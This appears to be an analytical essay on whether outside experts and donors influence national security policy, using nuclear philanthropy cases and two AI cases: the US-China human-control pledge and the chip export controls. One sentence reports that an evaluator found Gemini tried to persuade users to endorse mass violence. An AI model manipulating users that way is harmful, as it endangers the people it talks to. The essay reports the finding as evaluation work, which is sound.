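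The superforecasters were chosen because their past forecasts had been scored and found accurate, whereas Team B's members were known mainly for their opinions. Officials who plan to show secret files to outsiders would do better to choose people who have been right before and who disagree with one another, because otherwise they may get a second opinion that they could have predicted.

### What the AI companies know

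Companies hold many of the important secrets about AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers that Founders Pledge supported, describes AI risk as a public problem in private hands. Government laboratories led the development of nuclear weapons, and the early internet came out of Pentagon-funded research, but companies have built the leading AI models and own almost 94 percent of America's AI computing power. Their staff know the most about how the models work, what they can do and where they are vulnerable.

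Officials still know things that AI companies need. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to check whether its models pose nuclear risks. Anthropic can see every answer its model gives, but only someone who knows weapons secrets can judge whether an answer would help build a bomb. Egan and colleagues thought the same was true of other security fields, including cybersecurity and biological weapons.

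A company also decides how much to disclose and when. In 2024, Google agreed to report publicly on what its models could do. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing even a brief description of the model's safety, and took more than a month to publish a fuller evaluation. Egan and colleagues expected competition to make such delays worse. They wanted the government to rely on voluntary sharing for now but have a plan ready to make it compulsory.

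The companies can judge how dangerous a model is, and decide who may use it, before the government has settled on its own way of judging. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it restricted the model's release. The executive order that set up classified tests for such models came only in June.

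The director of the National Security Agency, who decides which models the order covers, also helps to set the tests. In its memo on the order, FAS objected that nobody outside government with the right technical skills would be able to catch a mistake. A mistake could delay a useful product for nothing or let a model go on sale without the safeguards it needs. Developers cannot see the tests either, so they cannot tell whether officials treat every company alike, and some may decide not to take part.

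Classifying the tests of AI models keeps them from people who might cheat on them, but also from many of those best able to spot a bad test. FAS proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests, which would bring in some of those experts. The centres would report whether a model was above the threshold, below it or too close to call, and the agency would still make the final decision.

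Most outside experts whom a foundation might fund know less about frontier models than the companies do. The main exceptions are a few independent evaluators. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. It estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, had even odds of completing software tasks that take a person about five minutes, and that GPT-5, released in 2025, had even odds on tasks that take more than two hours. Egan and colleagues used these figures to show officials how quickly the models were improving. Evaluators can also find problems that a developer has missed, as FAR.AI did when it found that Gemini tried to persuade users to endorse mass violence. But they can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access.

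Good general forecasters may not help much here. In 2022, a group of forecasters and subject experts put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 percent, but a Google model won gold. In another survey, most virologists expected no AI model to beat a top virology team at laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but an OpenAI model matched leading virologists by 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, even though both included specialists. People who had seen unreleased models might have done better, but nearly all of them worked for AI companies.

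An engineer at an AI company counts as an outside expert, but a donor cannot easily buy her knowledge, and officials have to consider how her employer's interests might affect what she tells them. Independent evaluators know less than she does but have less reason to slant their answers, so their work is most useful on questions where a company would lose money by answering honestly.

### What an agency can carry out

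Officials' clearest advantage is knowing how their own agencies work. The fate of the classified prediction market shows how much this matters. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and at least some of the forecasts seem to have been better than the usual reports. Yet one official estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020.

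For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Sixty percent cited bureaucratic politics. No office was responsible for putting the forecasts to use, and IARPA's job was to invent methods rather than run them. Some managers disliked a system that gave junior and senior analysts' views equal weight, or that would leave a record of their mistakes. Fifty-six percent cited decision-makers' lack of interest. One interviewee said few major decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent.

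Many of those interviewed said the market needed a senior official who wanted the forecasts and preferably controlled some money. Only 8 percent thought it was too hard to use, and the same share complained that its methods were obscure, so an outsider who spent a grant on a better website would not have fixed the main problem.

The researchers found people to interview largely through their own contacts in forecasting, and they recorded what those people believed the cause was, which may be wrong. All three researchers worked at universities, yet they got a convincing explanation by asking the right officials. Outsiders start with less of this kind of knowledge, but they can often catch up with a few months of interviews. Insiders do not always have it either, since the officials who built the market never found a permanent host for it.

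The FAS memo on testing AI models shows how much an outsider can work out from public documents. It named suitable research centres, described each step of the test and cited the contracting rule that would allow it, but it had to refer readers to the Pentagon and the centres for a firm cost estimate.

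## What other cases in nuclear policy show, including failures

Donors like to retell the story of the Nunn-Lugar Act because it ended well. Few people write about a grant that paid for three years of workshops and changed nothing. Because of this *selection bias*, someone who reads only the published stories will overestimate how often grants work, even if every story is true.

Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, wrote in *The Gift of Giving* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that it was hard to think of a big success in arms control that outsiders with grant money had not conceived, nurtured and popularised. He disclosed that he had conflicts of interest. Even if he was right, donors still need to know what share of grants lead to a success. Suppose foundations make 1,000 grants, 20 of them change a policy, and officials never change policy without outside help. Outsiders would then have contributed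 to every success, but only 2 percent of grants would have led to one.

Some funders were less impressed than Krepon. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes Mitchel Wallerstein, a former vice president of the MacArthur Foundation, on the end of the Cold War. He said many analysts seemed to think private support "probably did not have a major impact". Wallerstein also counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994.

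A fair sample should include these departures, although a funder may leave for reasons unrelated to its results. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) attributes the Hewlett Foundation's exit to a lack of measurable progress, but *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (ORS Impact, 2015) reports that Hewlett always meant the programme to be temporary. Onderco also found that thorough evaluations of nuclear grants were remarkably scarce, so most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in what it shows.

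### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

By 1986 the Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests and wanted the United States to do the same. One objection to a permanent ban was that nobody could be sure of detecting a small underground test. Seismometers detect such tests much more reliably when they are close to the test site, but no Western country had any near a Soviet site.

On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. Within seven weeks, scientists from the University of California, San Diego, had installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimates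 the first year's cost at $2.4 million. By November the Americans had instruments running at three places and planned to put better ones in boreholes 300 feet deep. They expected these to detect explosions of a few tons, far below the 150,000-ton treaty limit then in force.

American officials had not done this because the Reagan administration's priority was to measure large tests more accurately, so that the United States could ratify a 1974 treaty that limited their size. It had invited the Soviets to watch a test in Nevada and see an American measuring device at work, but they had not accepted. When Soviet seismologists asked for visas to help choose the sites in Nevada, the administration said they could visit the sites only if they also watched the test. The seismologists still planned to come to the United States in November and help NRDC choose the sites without seeing them.

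NRDC got into Kazakhstan partly because it was independent of Washington and partly because, like Moscow, it wanted a test ban. A critic could fairly say that the Soviets were using the project for publicity. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that in July they had still not decided whether the Americans could record Soviet tests after the testing pause ended. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist who conceived the project, thought they might not want foreigners to make precise measurements. He said the project could succeed anyway, because its ultimate aim was to end testing. But a country that admits foreign instruments while it has nothing to hide may not admit them later.

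The project's political effect was brief. On August 8 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, the first time it had passed a binding moratorium. NRDC credited the project with the vote, because it had persuaded Les Aspin and other moderates that Soviet attitudes to inspection might be changing. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure about two months later, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland, and the United States kept testing until 1992.

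The scientific work lasted longer. In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the site to test the stations' sensitivity. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, argues that private groups can achieve things politicians cannot. This is true of the access to Semipalatinsk. NRDC was not really displacing official work, since it offered to hand the project over to the American government. But it did not get the test ban it wanted.

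### A payment that officials could not make

In 2002, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) helped Serbia return highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, from a reactor site at Vinca to Russia. NTI gets most of its money from media owner Ted Turner and investor Warren Buffett. American officials already wanted to remove the uranium but had no legal authority to pay some of the costs. NTI gave $5 million. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2007), this payment prompted legal and policy changes that allowed Russia to take the uranium and dilute it until it was useless for weapons. The American government then removed material from civilian reactors in other countries.

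Without NTI, the government might have found a legal way to pay within a year or two, but even that delay could have been dangerous. If the wait would have been two years, with a 0.5 percent chance each year that someone would steal the uranium, NTI's $5 million removed about a 1 percent chance of theft. That was worth the price if preventing a theft was worth more than $500 million, which seems likely given what a terrorist could do with the material. The payment was worth even more if it led officials to start the later removals sooner.

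The result has also lasted, because anyone who wanted to use the diluted uranium in a bomb would have to enrich it again.

NTI's next large offer was ten times as big, and its benefits are much harder to identify. In 2006 it offered $50 million towards an international bank of reactor fuel. A country that relies on imported fuel may worry that its supplier will cut it off over a political quarrel. If it builds its own enrichment plant, it can also use the plant to make bomb material. A country that can buy from a bank has less reason to build its own plant. Governments had not set up such a bank, and NTI's money gave them a reason to contribute. They eventually put in roughly twice as much as NTI, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has stored the uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019.

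The bank could succeed even if no country ever buys from it. To show that it had worked, an evaluator would have to find a country that considered building an enrichment plant and decided not to because the bank existed. The bank came too late to stop Iran, which was already enriching uranium.

### The campaign for the Iran deal

The Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker, was the largest funder of nuclear advocacy when Coefficient Giving reviewed the field in 2015. Its budget was about $8 million a year, and one of its main concerns was a deal to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much of the budget went to campaigning for the deal.

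In July 2015 the United States, Iran and five other powers agreed that Iran would limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Officials had negotiated the agreement themselves, so the main job left for outsiders was to help it survive in Congress, which could reject it. The White House could lobby for the deal, but any independent experts and campaigners vouching for it had to come from outside government.

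The vote in Congress, though close, cannot by itself show whether the campaign saved the deal. In September, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 needed. But President Obama had promised to veto the resolution, and overriding him would have taken 67 votes. The campaign can therefore have saved the deal only if at least nine of the 42 senators on the other side would have voted differently without the campaign, which is a demanding condition.

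Toma listed the deal among the recent successes of the nuclear experts' community. But it was not a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, less than three years after the signing. By 2022, Toma estimated that Iran was three to six weeks from having enough material for a bomb. The MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* called the deal "moribund". The United States and Iran have since gone to war.

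Even so, a temporary limit on a dangerous programme could be worth much more than $8 million, though less than its supporters hoped in 2015. Suppose a donor that year saw a 60 percent chance that the limits would last ten years and a 40 percent chance that the next president would abandon them after three. The donor should have expected an average of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 3), or 7.2 years. Opponents of the deal would value those years much less, or even negatively, because they thought sanctions relief would help Iran's government pay for other threats.

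### MacArthur's large bet

Between October 2014 and June 2020, the MacArthur Foundation spent $100.8 million on 228 nuclear grants to 88 organisations. It wanted the world to stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium that could be used in weapons, and to get rid of existing stocks. The foundation hoped for a more stable system of treaties and norms by 2025, followed by a global agreement on these materials by 2030. Governments had discussed a treaty to end production for weapons but had not started formal negotiations.

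Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Challenges*, evaluated the programme for the foundation. They found that grantees had come up with credible proposals, reached senior congressional staff and kept experts and officials from rival countries talking. They gave four examples of decisions to which grantees had contributed:

- the closure of a plant in South Carolina that was meant to turn plutonium into reactor fuel
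- American funding for research on submarine fuel that would be much harder to use in a bomb
- workable options for Japan's surplus plutonium
- plans for long-term storage in Finland.

Dividing the whole budget by these four decisions gives about $25 million each, but this is a poor estimate of what a policy change costs. The true cost could be lower, because the four decisions were only examples and the programme also paid for much else. It could also be higher, because the grantees only contributed to the decisions, some of which might have gone the same way without them.

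The programme remained far from its larger goals. During those years the United States withdrew from the Iran deal, a treaty on medium-range missiles and another on observation flights. The evaluators could not link the grants to the number of nuclear weapons in the world or the number of countries that had them. They also saw no clear path from what grantees had achieved to the goals for 2025 and 2030.

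Gienapp and colleagues called most of the work on treaties and diplomacy "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline without reversing it. Slowing a decline can be as valuable as speeding up progress. A grant that keeps a useful treaty in force for two more years does as much good as one that brings about a similar treaty two years early. The benefit is harder to prove, though, because the evaluator sees only that things got worse.

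The evaluators could not tell whether the trouble was bad luck, a lack of data or a flawed plan. Grantees had struggled to influence the most senior officials in the Trump administration, which doubted the value of international agreements. Grantees did better when a government was already considering a decision and wanted technical advice.

### After MacArthur left

At the end of 2020, MacArthur decided to stop making nuclear grants. The board had doubts about the main goal, and the foundation's leadership was also changing. John Palfrey had become president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left to run Ploughshares in 2020, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*.

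MacArthur's reasons for leaving matter to anyone who wants to use its exit to measure the marginal value of nuclear grants. If a funder leaves because its grantees are weak, that weakness may explain their later troubles as much as the lost money does. The exit is more like an experiment when the funder leaves because its new president prefers other causes. MacArthur seems to have had both kinds of reason.

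In *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, Founders Pledge expected a funding shortfall of more than $7 million after allowing for MacArthur's closing grants and Longview Philanthropy's new programme. If MacArthur's exit endangered no important work, donors could spend the money needed to fill that gap on something else. Founders Pledge paid for Toma's study to help find out whether the exit did endanger such work.

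#### How much money disappeared

Toma estimated private nuclear funding at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Without MacArthur's money, about $32 million would remain. Ruhl put the total at about $30 million by 2023.

It is less clear how much of the fall MacArthur caused. Coefficient Giving estimated foundation funding at about $30 million a year in 2015, when MacArthur was still giving. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that used the same database as Toma, lists $83.7 million for 2018, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. Most of that drop came before MacArthur announced its exit in 2021. Part of it may be an artefact of the data, since large multi-year grants can inflate a single year's total and the newest figures in such databases are often incomplete.

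MacArthur also withdrew slowly. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, it made 52 closing grants worth about $30 million in total. The programme did not end until 2024, so 2022 was too early to look for damage from the withdrawal.

#### Who lost out

Toma had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. Some programmes were exposed, such as Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which relied on MacArthur for more than half its funding, according to *'A big blow'* (2021), a Politico article by Bryan Bender. But there seems to be no public count of the jobs or programmes lost.

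The best evidence is a second evaluation, the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews up to July 2024. MacArthur's closing grants had included $12.8 million in flexible support for ten organisations it considered central to the field. Nearly half of the ten had found at least some replacement money. A couple of grantees thought that they or the field were in crisis, a couple felt confident, and most were anxious but hopeful.

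A few other grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. If this was common, the organisations were keeping their established experts but losing the people who might have replaced them, which would do little visible harm for several years.

The damage from losing a funder is hard to judge from what grantees say. After the announcement, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" about losing one of its major funders. Its director, John Tierney, later told Inside Philanthropy that the group was "very stable" and would adjust. Both statements may have been honest, and the appeal may have raised the money that made the group stable. An organisation's accounts a year after a loss are better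 evidence for a donor than its fundraising letters at the time.

#### Who replaced the money

Toma's low estimate of the remaining gap assumed that Longview would give around $10 million a year. Longview was relying on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in late 2022. Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023.

Larger replacements came in 2025. The nuclear consortium led by Carnegie started with $10.2 million to give over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur had given annually. Carnegie, by then the largest remaining funder, also gave $3.2 million to seven organisations to study how AI and other new technologies affect nuclear risks, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear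 Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025).

The new money was for different work. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the consortium's first 12 grants. Three are about outer space and several are about escalation, but no project title mentions ending the production of weapons material. The grants also pay for particular projects, whereas MacArthur's closing grants had let the ten central organisations decide how to spend the money. An organisation could therefore win one of the new grants and still be unable to keep an analyst whose subject funders no longer favoured.

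The US government did not fill the gap either. By April 2025 the Trump administration was cutting staff, withdrawing grants from outside researchers and planning to merge two arms control bureaus at the State Department, according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). Its fiscal 2026 budget request proposed about $185 million less for non-proliferation and $5.5 billion more for nuclear weapons work, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The proposed non-proliferation cut was about 12 times MacArthur's average yearly giving.

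#### What the exit can and cannot measure

MacArthur's exit is fairly good evidence that its grants had displaced little other funding. If governments or other donors had been ready to pay for the same work, they would probably have done so once MacArthur left. But they replaced only part of the money, mostly years later and for other subjects. FTX's collapse complicates this, because Longview might otherwise have replaced most of the money quite quickly.

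However, work that nobody else will fund is not necessarily valuable. To judge what the grants were worth, an evaluator would need to find out what grantees stopped doing when the grants ended and whether any official missed it. A briefing that ended without complaint was probably worth little, while a cancelled dialogue that diplomats tried to revive with their own money was probably worth a lot. No study of this kind seems to have been published.

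Events since MacArthur's announcement don't show whether losing its $15 million a year mattered. Relations between nuclear powers have worsened, but they were already worsening while MacArthur was still giving, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would have overwhelmed any effect of the lost funding.

The exit also removed almost a third of the field's money, so its effects reflect the value of a large block of grants rather than of the last dollar. If returns are logarithmic, cutting funding from $47 million to $32 million loses k × log(47/32), or about 0.38k, for some constant k. Valuing all $15 million at the rate of the last dollar before the exit gives k × 15/47, or about 0.32k. The loss is about a fifth larger than this estimate because deeper cuts reach better projects.

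### Where outsiders succeeded

Outsiders did best when someone with power already wanted to act but lacked one thing that a few million dollars or a few experts could supply. Soviet scientists were willing to host American instruments in Kazakhstan but had no official American partner on terms they liked. American officials wanted to remove the uranium from Vinca but lacked permission to pay for part of the job. Japan and Finland had nuclear material to deal with and could benefit from technical advice.

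Outside funders and experts did much worse when they needed a president or a rival government to change position and stick to it. NRDC did not get Reagan to stop nuclear tests, and MacArthur's grantees could not get the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to their stocks of weapons material. Political victories were also easy to reverse. The House's vote against testing lasted about two months and American participation in the Iran deal lasted less than three years, whereas the uranium taken from Vinca is still harmless.

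The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a partial exception, because campaigners won a large and lasting diplomatic victory. Onderco describes how they helped push the treaty through the United Nations and then persuaded many countries to ratify it. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined, and none has disarmed because of it. Onderco cites the scholar Keith Krause's suggestion that the security issues easiest for private groups to work on are often those where success makes the least difference.

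Onderco's study included more than 40 interviews with campaigners, experts and funders. He concluded that outside groups had "not really" reduced the risk of nuclear use directly, but had built networks and brought new people and ideas into the debate. Carnegie paid for the study, which makes the unflattering first finding more believable. The evidence for the more positive finding is weaker, since some interviewees counted speaking at a conference as impact.

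There is also a bias in the other direction. A $5 million payment for a shipment of uranium leaves receipts, a date and an empty storage room. Years of conversations that slowly made a future president more cautious about nuclear weapons might do far more good, but an evaluator would probably never find out about their effect.

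## Two AI cases: human control of nuclear weapons and chip export controls

Outside experts worked on two of the best-known decisions about AI and national security before governments made them. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Two years earlier, the Biden administration had barred American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips. Private donors paid for some of the experts' work in both cases.

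### Five years of unofficial talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI. They announced no way to verify that either country was keeping the agreement.

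American and Chinese experts had been discussing such questions since 2019. At a conference in Beijing that July, people from Brookings proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Fu and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, set it up, and the first meeting took place in October. By January 2025 there had been 11 rounds, held in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video. Several participants described the dialogue in a public Brookings discussion, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

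For the first few years the teams published nothing about the talks, so that people could speak freely. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought these were among its most useful products. They made it harder for either the Americans or the Chinese to claim that the other side's engineers didn't understand the dangers of military AI, and to use that as an excuse for cutting corners to keep up.

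Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios for the group. In one type, a mistake by an AI-enabled weapon threatened to escalate a conventional war, and the script did not identify which country was responsible. Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned from this what the other feared most.

They then compiled a glossary. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, reported from the Tsinghua side that the teams had reached consensus on 25 terms. But Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the first six entries as a comparison of definitions the two governments had already published, so the teams may have agreed on less than "consensus" suggests.

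Brookings published that account shortly before American and Chinese officials held their own first meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The account listed several shared understandings, including that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents endorsed a very similar position six months later.

### Who can claim the Lima statement?

Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been Biden's under secretary of defence for policy, said in January 2025 that Brookings was proud the two presidents had endorsed this principle, but he did not say the dialogue had caused them to. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped to pay for the talks, attributed the agreement to the glossary. But the teams did not publish the glossary until August 2024, when the governments had already been negotiating for most of a year.

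Founders Pledge wrote that it was proud to have funded US-China dialogues on AI that "preceded" the statement. "Preceded" means only that the talks came first, but in the same article Founders Pledge also called the statement the product of years of patient work.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. China tends to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would separate Beijing from Moscow. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also mentions months of reported resistance. Sullivan called unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for official ones, and he gave them no credit for the statement. He was describing his own administration's success, so he had a reason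 to emphasise the officials' part.

The record from 2023 mostly supports him. By February of that year, the United States, Britain and France had committed to human control over nuclear weapons, and Washington had put the commitment into a draft declaration on military AI for other countries to sign. American diplomats later removed the passage because some governments were not ready for it, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*. In November 2023, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that the White House wanted to discuss the subject with China, and a Hong Kong newspaper predicted that the two presidents would soon make a pledge on it. Nobody outside government needed to persuade Washington, so any minds the unofficial talks changed were probably in Beijing.

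They could have done so, because the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments, according to Xiao and Zhu. Yet in the same article, from April 2024, Xiao and Zhu called official talks on military AI unlikely, partly because of the coming American election. Both are Chinese experts close to the dialogue, and they gave no hint that their government was becoming more open to an agreement, though they may have known more than they could publish.

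The order of events is also weak evidence of influence. Suppose a donor starts with a 20 percent chance that the talks influenced the Lima statement. If they did, the experts would almost certainly have agreed on the principle first, say with a probability of 95 percent. If they did not, the experts would probably have agreed on it anyway, because hardly anyone wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Say that probability is 80 percent. By Bayes' rule, learning that the experts agreed first changes the chance of influence to

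(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.23

With these invented figures, learning that the experts took the position before the presidents did should raise the donor's estimate only from 20 percent to 23 percent. An unusual phrase that appeared in the experts' papers and then in the presidents' statement would be much stronger evidence.

The wording of the Lima statement is one small clue of this kind. The American, British and French commitment covered every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which could extend to the systems that warn a president of an attack. The Lima statement covers only the decision, as did the principle that Brookings published. The experts may have discovered which version China could accept, but the negotiators might have dropped the harder part without their help, to save the easier part.

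#### The money and the law

The Berggruen Institute, based in Los Angeles, and Minderoo, an Australian foundation, funded the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Founders Pledge did not name the dialogues it meant or say when it paid for them. Its report on its fund links to both Brookings and another organisation, INHR. Its $50,000 for briefings on the Brookings and Hoover talks was among its 2025 grants, too late to have affected Lima. Its earlier money may have gone to talks other than Brookings-Tsinghua, in which case Brookings and Founders Pledge are claiming credit for separate contributions to the same sentence.

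Founders Pledge also noted that the principle entered American law within weeks. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed that December, made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision states a policy but sets no penalties. Congress had been working on the bill for months before the Lima meeting, so the meeting may have had no influence on the provision.

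#### How much the talks could have changed

Washington's earlier commitment and Sullivan's account are good evidence that the statement could have happened without the unofficial talks. The best argument that the talks made it happen sooner is that Chinese officials had received reports on the subject for years and were better prepared when the Americans raised it. That is plausible, but only Chinese officials or records could confirm it.

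The similar wording is thin evidence, and the only evidence here, for better content. R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the dialogue, made a modest version of this claim in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said that unofficial talks can never have more access than official ones, but that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and can use the ideas they produce.

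The talks were decisive only if Beijing would have refused without them, and no published account supports that. Even if the talks deserve full credit for the statement, they may not have achieved much. Neither country is known to have planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and Sullivan valued the agreement mainly because it showed that the two rivals could manage a risk together.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

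At a summit in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. An American participant in a separate unofficial dialogue told DefenseScoop anonymously that AI would probably not have been on the summit's list of results without such dialogues, because officials had to feel comfortable recommending the subject to their leaders. *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, the article quoting the participant, names neither the organiser nor the funder of that dialogue. ChatGPT's release a year earlier was another obvious reason to discuss AI, and Biden said after the summit that every major leader he met wanted to talk about the technology.

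The talks in Thailand were more practical than a summit could be. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused an invented country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country that owned the weapon could prove how it had tested it, so the group began drafting standards for testing and for investigating accidents. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to report to them afterwards.

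The official meeting in Geneva, held at about the same time as the one in Thailand, went badly. Sullivan wrote that it produced no significant results, although the two sides identified risks that needed more work. Ryan Hass of Brookings called it "shambolic" and said the diplomats had not agreed on an agenda or on what they hoped to achieve. By then Brookings and Tsinghua had spent more than four years on the subject and had kept both governments informed, but this had not been enough to give officials a common agenda.

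The Biden administration did not try again. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue, a Chinese spokesman confirmed (Malay Mail, 2026). The two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later the governments announced that they would hold another exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In their texts, the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing kept to "AI" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

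Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents for a US–China incident channel to work (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). He said the two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the channel and for exchanges on testing advanced models before release, but he did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

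Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said on television afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go far beyond the Lima statement, but it would be easy to deny or forget because neither government put it in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

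Christian Ruhl and the Center for a New American Security had recommended hotlines for AI incidents several years before the governments agreed to this one. But the superpowers have used hotlines since the 1960s, so officials could easily have thought of another without help from outside funders.

### Where the chip controls came from

The second case involves much more money and coercion. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it expected to refuse most applications. Sullivan had said the month before that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the aim was to wear down China's AI capabilities by exploiting American control of a few essential parts of the supply chain.

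The claim that outsiders contributed rests largely on Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Jason Matheny founded in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. In 2020, two CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, proposed that democratic countries restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that China would have to keep buying advanced chips from them. CSET later reported that the Chinese military depended on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. Emily Weinstein, also at CSET, proposed a new export control regime to a commission that advises Congress on China.

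Several of CSET's people joined the Biden administration before it imposed the controls. Matheny took a senior technology post at the White House, and Khan and Tarun Chhabra worked on technology at the National Security Council. CSET's ideas had a more direct route into policy than the Harvard researchers' ideas had in 1991, because some of the people who had written about chips could now help write the rules.

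Officials had begun restricting exports to Chinese technology companies before CSET had much to tell them. In May 2019, a few months after the centre opened, the first Trump administration put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to the companies it names. It added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020, according to the timeline in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. The October 2022 rules had support from both parties in Congress, and some Republicans wanted them tougher, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

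Biden administration officials disagreed about how far the chip export controls should go. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon, according to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*. He recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while his department wanted a narrower list. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later called the controls mere "speed bumps" and thought it foolish to try to hold China back. CSET's former staff were therefore working on the side that wanted wider controls, at a time when a determined official could influence the outcome.

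#### What CSET may have changed

CSET very likely had some effect, given where its people were working. But an administration that wanted a large lead in AI would have hired somebody to plan for it, and Matheny had run IARPA before he founded CSET. He and some of his colleagues might well have reached the White House without Open Philanthropy.

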